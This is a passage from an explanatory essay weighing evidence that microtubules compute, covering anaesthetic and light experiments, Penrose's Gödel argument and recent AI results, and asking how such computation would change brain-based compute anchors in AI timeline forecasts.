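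In 2023 Kalra and colleagues worked out how far energy travels through a microtubule by adding a dye that captures energy from tryptophan and measuring the drop in fluorescence. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* (Roeloffs and Tuszynski, 2026) gives the distance as 6.64 nanometres, which is farther than the standard theory of energy hopping between molecules predicts. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened the distance.

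Roeloffs and Tuszynski take this as proof that quantum states in microtubules last up to five nanoseconds. But a molecule can stay excited for nanoseconds after the coherence between its possible states has gone, as ordinary fluorescent dyes do. Echternach more cautiously says that whether the data show coherent energy movement depends on the model used to interpret them. The energy also moved slightly less than the length of one tubulin, about eight nanometres, so the result doesn't show signals passing across a large network. Orch OR predicts the anaesthetics' effect, but a drug that lodges among the tryptophans could also disturb ordinary hopping of energy between them.

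### Experiments with anaesthetics and behaviour

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by acting on microtubules, drugs that stabilise microtubules might interfere with that action. Khan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats*, gave eight male rats epothilone B, a cancer drug that reaches the brain. They timed how long the rats took under 4% isoflurane to lose the righting reflex, the ability to turn over when placed on their backs. The researchers timing them did not know which injections contained the drug. The rats took an average of 69 seconds longer after treatment than before, with increases in seven of the eight.

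The experiment's weakness is that every rat had its sessions without epothilone first, so growing tolerance to isoflurane could look like an effect of epothilone. Four rats that had no epothilone also slowed by 69 seconds over about 70 days of repeated anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues argue that tolerance would have added at most about 40 seconds over the much shorter main experiment. But when they excluded eight outlying measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the difference fell to between 13 and 43 seconds, so tolerance of that size could explain almost all of the difference. A control group anaesthetised on the same schedule without epothilone would have separated the two effects.

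Other studies make it more likely that the effect is real. Ma and Wang report that Li and colleagues (2025) broadly replicated the finding in mice with several drugs that act on microtubules. A 2015 study of breast cancer surgery found that patients who had received taxanes, which also stabilise microtubules, needed more opioid painkiller but not significantly more anaesthetic.

These experiments suggest that the condition of microtubules affects an animal's behaviour, but they don't show that microtubules compute. Stabilising microtubules could disturb the transport of supplies to synapses, and so change synaptic signalling and the response to anaesthesia. Khan and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with classical theories, although they think known mechanisms favour the quantum one. A model of task performance would represent an effect on transport as a change in the strength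 or timing of synaptic signals, which would take little extra computation.

### Electrical oscillations and classical control

The ordinary movement of ions can explain the electrical oscillations that Cantero and colleagues (2018) found in microtubules. Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group has made stronger claims. It reports resonances in microtubules at frequencies from kilohertz to terahertz, and says that in cultured neurons, signals from microtubules tracked firing more closely than the membrane voltage did. When the group applied electromagnetic waves at the resonant frequencies, the voltage between neighbouring neurons changed.

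If other laboratories confirm this, it would be the most direct evidence that fast activity in microtubules affects neural signals. It would support the case for classical computation in microtubules at least as much as the case for quantum computation. But most of the results come from a single group, so Echternach treats them as unconfirmed.

Microtubules seem to take part in something like computation in *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that walks on 14 bundles of cilia. Larson and colleagues (2022) identified 32 states in its gait, which followed one another in regular patterns. Cutting the microtubule fibres that link the bundles disrupted coordination locally, and a drug that breaks down microtubules disrupted it throughout the cell. The mechanism is classical, and five bits are enough to label the 32 states, while one micrometre of microtubule contains about 1,600 tubulins. Nothing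 in the organism's behaviour suggests that each tubulin works as a separate processor.

### The case for the theory, and what remains unmeasured

Wiest, who led the rat study, combines many of these findings into one argument in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported* (2025). He begins with two old puzzles about inhaled anaesthetics. Their potency closely follows how well they dissolve in olive oil, and half a dose of one plus half a dose of another usually works like a full dose. He thinks this suggests that they share a main target, and that microtubules fit better than ion channels. He also cites the light experiments, Bandyopadhyay's resonances and signs of entanglement reported in conscious people in a 2022 brain-scanning study.

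The argument's strongest claim is that microtubules may contribute to anaesthesia. Wiest accepts that other targets contribute too, since mice with non-working receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA partly resist isoflurane. The step from anaesthesia to a quantum state across the brain relies much more on the scanning study. According to Ma and Wang, no independent group has replicated it, and a critic has argued that blood flow and pulsation of the brain could produce the same signal.

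Ma and Wang credit the microtubule theory with emerging physical support and with experiments that could count against it. But they note that most of the evidence comes from outside living brains, and they conclude that no quantum theory of consciousness yet meets their standards for physical feasibility, explanation and testing. Roeloffs and Tuszynski support the idea of quantum processing in microtubules but say that the lack of experimental confirmation has cast doubt on gravitational collapse.

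Experiments have not settled how long quantum coherence lasts in microtubules, though some researchers write as if they had. Ma and Wang call 10^-8 to 10^-6 seconds a reasonable range, based partly on how long excited states last. Sergi and colleagues say experiments have found coherence times of 10^-6 to 10^-4 seconds, citing a study from the research on conduction and resonance. Neither kind of measurement is enough to show coherence, because classical objects can also store energy and resonate.

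In October 2026 Echternach wrote that nobody had yet measured the decoherence time in intact microtubules. Echternach proposes firing a series of extremely short laser pulses at purified microtubules and looking for oscillations that reveal coherence between electronic states. Coherence lasting tens of picoseconds would show up clearly. If coherence never lasted longer than 10^-13 seconds, Echternach would consider a functional quantum role for microtubules effectively ruled out.

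## Whether computation inside neurons would raise what AI needs

Even if microtubules do compute, a brain-compute anchor should rise only if an AI would have to reproduce that computation, or do something else that takes as much computing power, to match what people can do.

### What one cell passes to another

The signalling argument is that a model can leave out anything inside a cell that never changes the signals the cell sends. Carlsmith credits it to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. A modeller can use the argument to decide which processes matter, but not to estimate how much computation they take, because even a short output can take a lot of computation to produce. For example, a chess program may examine millions of positions to choose a move that can be specified in 12 bits.

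A person's output rate also doesn't show how much computation produces it. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about 10^9. The low output rate doesn't imply that a computer running at 10 FLOP/s could do a person's job.

Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, roughly estimated that a spike carries 10 bits. A neuron that fires once a second would then send 10 bits per second. If its microtubules performed 10^16 operations in that time, that would be 10^15 operations for each bit sent. This is possible in principle, because for most functions that turn a set of yes-or-no inputs into a single yes or no, the number of operations needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a neuron has thousands of inputs.

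Synapses seem badly suited to transmitting the results of so much computation. At some of them, fewer than one spike in ten releases any neurotransmitter. Such noise limits how precise a neuron's output can be. It doesn't limit how much computation the output takes to produce, but it would be odd for a cell to use 10^15 operations to compute a bit and then usually fail to transmit it.

The retina gives a more direct test, because researchers can measure both the light going in and the spikes coming out. Carlsmith describes two artificial networks that predict those spikes. One, trained on salamander cells, reached a correlation above 0.7, against a ceiling of about 0.8 set by the cells' own reliability. The other, trained on primate cells, captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Scaled up to a whole retina, they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The retina has about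 10^8 signalling cells, and if each had the capacity that Hameroff and Penrose attribute to a neuron, the total would be 10^24 operations per second. Networks with nothing like microtubules can therefore predict much of the retina's output with at most a ten-billionth as many operations.

Both networks were given only small black-and-white images, and the variation they did not capture might matter. The retina also changes less with experience than the cortex does. Someone could argue that microtubules do their computing in the cortex, perhaps in learning, where their effect on a neuron's signals might appear only days later.

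The signalling argument has another gap because it treats cells one at a time. If a quantum state spanned many neurons, as Orch OR proposes, their outputs could be correlated in ways that no set of separate cell models would reproduce, and a modeller would have to treat the whole group as one unit. The group would still affect behaviour only through its outputs, but those outputs might be much harder to predict.

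### Parts and useful operations

Carlsmith's chip example shows that a count of parts can greatly exceed the number of useful operations. Counting the V100's transistors gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^14, mostly because each operation needs many transistors. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers uses more than 20,000, so a chip with as many transistors as the V100, made entirely of such circuits, would hold about a million of them and could do at most 10^15 multiplications per second. A real chip also needs transistors to store and move data.

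The V100 example only partly answers the microtubule count. Dividing 10^27 by the V100's factor of 200,000 leaves 5 × 10^21, still five million times the usual 10^15, and nobody knows the right factor for tubulins. Carlsmith adds that counting parts without understanding the system could also give too low a figure.

Carlsmith suggests another measure of a machine's capacity, the FLOP/s needed for the hardest useful task that anyone could program it to do. For a V100 this gives the right answer, 10^14. It also distinguishes computing from being hard to simulate. Predicting exactly how a leaf will fall takes an enormous calculation, but nobody can program a leaf to do arithmetic. A neuron can be programmed to some degree, since changing its synaptic weights changes how it responds to its inputs. Someone would have to show two things to credit microtubules with 10^16 operations per second on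 this measure: that different patterns of tubulin states make a neuron compute usefully different things, and that imitating them takes that many FLOP/s. He admits that it is hard to say what would count as programming a brain.

The philosopher Rosa Cao doubts that the brain's computations have a single correct description. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Rosa Cao* (2019), she says that many models are possible, and that they reproduce different types of behaviour to within a given error. If she is right, both tubulin switches and spikes could be legitimate to count, and a forecaster should choose between them based on which behaviour the AI has to match.

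### Whether thinking needs quantum effects

Litt, Eliasmith and colleagues (2006), in *Is the Brain a Quantum Computer?*, compare explaining thought by quantum physics to explaining bird flight by the bonds between atoms in feathers. The bonds make a feather stiff and strong, but anyone who knows its shape, stiffness and strength can explain flight without mentioning the bonds. Similarly, transistors rely on quantum physics, but engineers design them so that single quantum events don't change a computation's result.

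Some of their supporting arguments are weaker than others. Their claim that quantum states disappear too quickly to affect neurons relies on Tegmark's calculation, whose assumptions are disputed. They also point out that microtubules occur throughout the plant and animal kingdoms, and ask whether carrots and rutabagas are conscious. But plants have ion channels too, and this is no reason to doubt that ion channels matter in nerves.

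Litt and colleagues make a better argument about errors. An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing several copies and taking a majority vote. A quantum computer can't do this, because an unknown qubit can't be copied and measuring one to check for errors ends its superposition. Engineers instead spread the information over several entangled qubits and measure them jointly. Litt and colleagues find it implausible that evolution produced the same method, and leave it to supporters of quantum theories to show how a cell would do it.

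Litt and colleagues' most important argument for AI is that the brain has no evident need for quantum computation. Quantum computers are known to be faster at particular problems, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, and people show no special talent for these. A quantum method can also be slower on small problems. Litt and colleagues compare a method that takes 9,000 × n^7 steps with one that takes 2^n. The first takes far fewer steps when n is large, but the second takes fewer for every n from 2 to 53. Even if they are wrong about microtubules, an AI on ordinary chips has no quantum advantage to make up for as long as people don't outperform ordinary computers in the way a quantum computer would.

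Hameroff replied in *The Brain Is Both Neurocomputer and Quantum Computer* (2007), arguing that Orch OR is compatible with ordinary neural computation because the quantum steps take place in dendrites while a neuron adds up its inputs, before it fires. He linked conscious moments to gamma waves, the brain's 40-per-second rhythm, and questioned whether neural computation alone could explain how widely these waves synchronise.

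The reply makes Orch OR harder to dismiss as a rival to neuroscience, but it also makes the theory vulnerable to the signalling argument. If the quantum step helps decide whether a neuron fires, it affects behaviour through the firing, so a model has to capture only the firing. Gamma synchrony is also not an example of a task that people can do and an ordinary computer can't.

### More computation, a different machine, or no machine at all

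In its simplest form, the microtubule objection says that the brain does more classical computation than synapse counts suggest. If so, AI would need more of the same chips, and the forecast date would move back by however long it takes to build them. Hameroff argued this when he told a podcast host that microtubules push the goalpost into the future. The retina and the V100 GPU are both directly relevant to this claim.

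If microtubules compute by quantum means, FLOP/s might be the wrong unit. A quantum computer could feasibly do calculations that would take ordinary chips an impossible number of steps, so a forecaster would have to follow progress in quantum hardware as well. This possibility wouldn't support the figure of 10^27. Any delay to AI could also be short if a small quantum processor were enough.

Penrose holds that human understanding isn't computable, in which case no number of FLOP/s would be enough. Standard quantum computers wouldn't help either, because they can compute only what an ordinary computer could, given enough time and memory. In his view, a machine that understood would have to use the new physics that he believes ends superpositions.

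Penrose's argument starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. If a set of formal rules is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic, and able to be followed by a computer, it cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose says mathematicians can nevertheless see that such rules are consistent, so their understanding must go beyond any set of rules, and therefore beyond any computer.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson answered Penrose at a 2016 symposium. In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson says that Penrose "should speak for himself". Aaronson is confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, but he has no idea about some of the more exotic extensions of set theory and has to judge by trial and error. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from guessing in the same fallible way, because the theorem limits a machine that never makes mistakes, and human mathematicians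 do make them. Alan Turing gave much the same answer in his paper on machine intelligence.

At the symposium, Penrose offered an argument from evolution instead. He said that a procedure for producing mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger, so natural selection must have given people a general ability to understand, which he maintained is not algorithmic. Aaronson replied that claims about what could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. The larger problem is that Penrose gave no argument that this ability is not algorithmic. A general ability could be useful, evolve, and still be an algorithm.

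Aaronson credits Penrose with naming a physical difference between brains and computers, which few other AI sceptics have tried to do. But he sees no evidence that brains solve uncomputable problems. He also doesn't see how that ability would explain consciousness, since a device with it would seem just as robotic as a computer.

### What AI on ordinary chips has shown

In 2020, Carlsmith gave three examples of human tasks. He chose two of them, the hour-long coding problem and the review of a *Nature* submission, before the release of results from GPT-3, an early large language model. On coding, the evaluator METR (November 2026) reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that the best public models succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take skilled people up to 27 hours.

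The reviewing task requires work as good as an average reviewer's. *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's comments with those of reviewers for *Nature*'s family of journals. About 31% of GPT-4's points overlapped with a human reviewer's, compared with about 29% between two human reviewers. Overlap is an imperfect measure of quality, but GPT-4 is now more than three years old.

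Carlsmith's remaining example was a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a six-hour mathematics contest for university students. In December 2025, a system built by Axiom Math solved all 12 of that year's problems, though it needed more than six hours for some of them. Models have since gone far beyond contest problems. "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct.

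All of this ran on ordinary chips, and the world doesn't have enough of them to supply 10^27 FLOP/s. In early 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips together matched about 15 million Nvidia H100 processors. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, that is 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Even if the total has since grown several times over, 10^27 is still more than ten thousand times larger. So whatever microtubules do, a task that an AI now completes as fast as a person can't require 10^27 FLOP/s.

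Penrose could reply that a computer-checked proof is produced by following formal rules, which computers have always been able to do, and that Alpöge guided Claude's approach through much of the work. Neither the proof nor the Putnam result refutes the argument from Gödel. But the Putnam result makes the argument less important to a forecaster, because it shows that a computer can solve new, difficult mathematical problems without non-computable understanding, whether or not people have it.

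An AI could match people on every one of Carlsmith's tasks without having any conscious experience, so we can conclude little about consciousness from these results. If Orch OR is right about where experience comes from, that would be relevant to whether such an AI has a mind, but not to when such an AI will arrive.

They also leave room for tasks that no AI has matched. Carlsmith's question covers everything a human brain can do, and his examples include neurosurgery and calligraphy. People also learn from far less data than AI does. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens. Extra computation inside neurons could be part of the reason, but so could better learning methods or what evolution has built in. AI developers have so far made up for the difference with more data.

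### What changes in a forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) to forecast transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, and then when someone could afford it. One anchor multiplied brain FLOP/s by the length of a human upbringing, and another counted the computation done by the brains of all our ancestors over the course of evolution. She gave most weight to anchors in which brain FLOP/s determines the AI model's size, which in turn determines how much data it needs. Her median date was about 2050.

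In a 2022 update, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to about 2040. She now thought AI could be transformative at a somewhat lower level of ability, and that training on short tasks was more likely to be enough. She didn't cite a new estimate of the brain's computing power as a reason.

The upbringing anchor is the easiest to work through. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

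10^27 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^36 FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is 500 times the lower figure and one two-billionth of the higher one, 10^36 FLOP. Current chips perform roughly a trillion FLOP per joule, so a training run at the higher figure would use more than a thousand years of the world's present energy supply. Cotra's model-size anchors would rise even more, because a larger model would also need more data.

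Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and longtime critic of such forecasts, objected to using the brain to estimate what AI needs in a 2021 LessWrong post, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He noted that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. If he is right, neither the microtubule count nor the synapse count is relevant to how much computation AI needs.

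A few weeks earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead Open Philanthropy, had defended a more modest use of the method in *Biological Anchors Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines*. He argued that the anchors help show how late transformative AI could plausibly arrive. Possible computation in microtubules is a bigger problem for this use, because an estimate of the latest plausible date has to include everything that might require a lot of computing power.

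A forecaster who isn't sure can give a small probability to AI needing 10^36 FLOP. This should be lower than the probability that microtubules compute, because their computation would also have to matter to the task and have no substitute that takes less computation. Carlsmith gave about a 5% probability that a model representing every neuron and synapse would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s, so a forecast based on his numbers may already include some allowance for higher requirements like these.

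Suppose the probability is 1%, with the other 99% on 10^24. The effect depends on which summary the forecaster reports:

| Summary | Without the microtubule figure | With 1% on it |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Average | 10^24 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
| Average of the exponents | 24 | 24.12, or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

A more realistic forecast would spread the 99% over a range. If it followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, the median would rise by about 6%.

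The ordinary average of the possible compute requirements is a poor guide here because it depends almost entirely on the unlikely case. Even a one-in-a-billion chance of needing 10^36 FLOP would raise it a thousandfold. Estimates of when transformative AI will arrive are less sensitive. If needing that much compute would delay it by 50 years, a 1% chance of that adds six months to the average arrival date and takes at most one percentage point off the probability of arrival by any given year.
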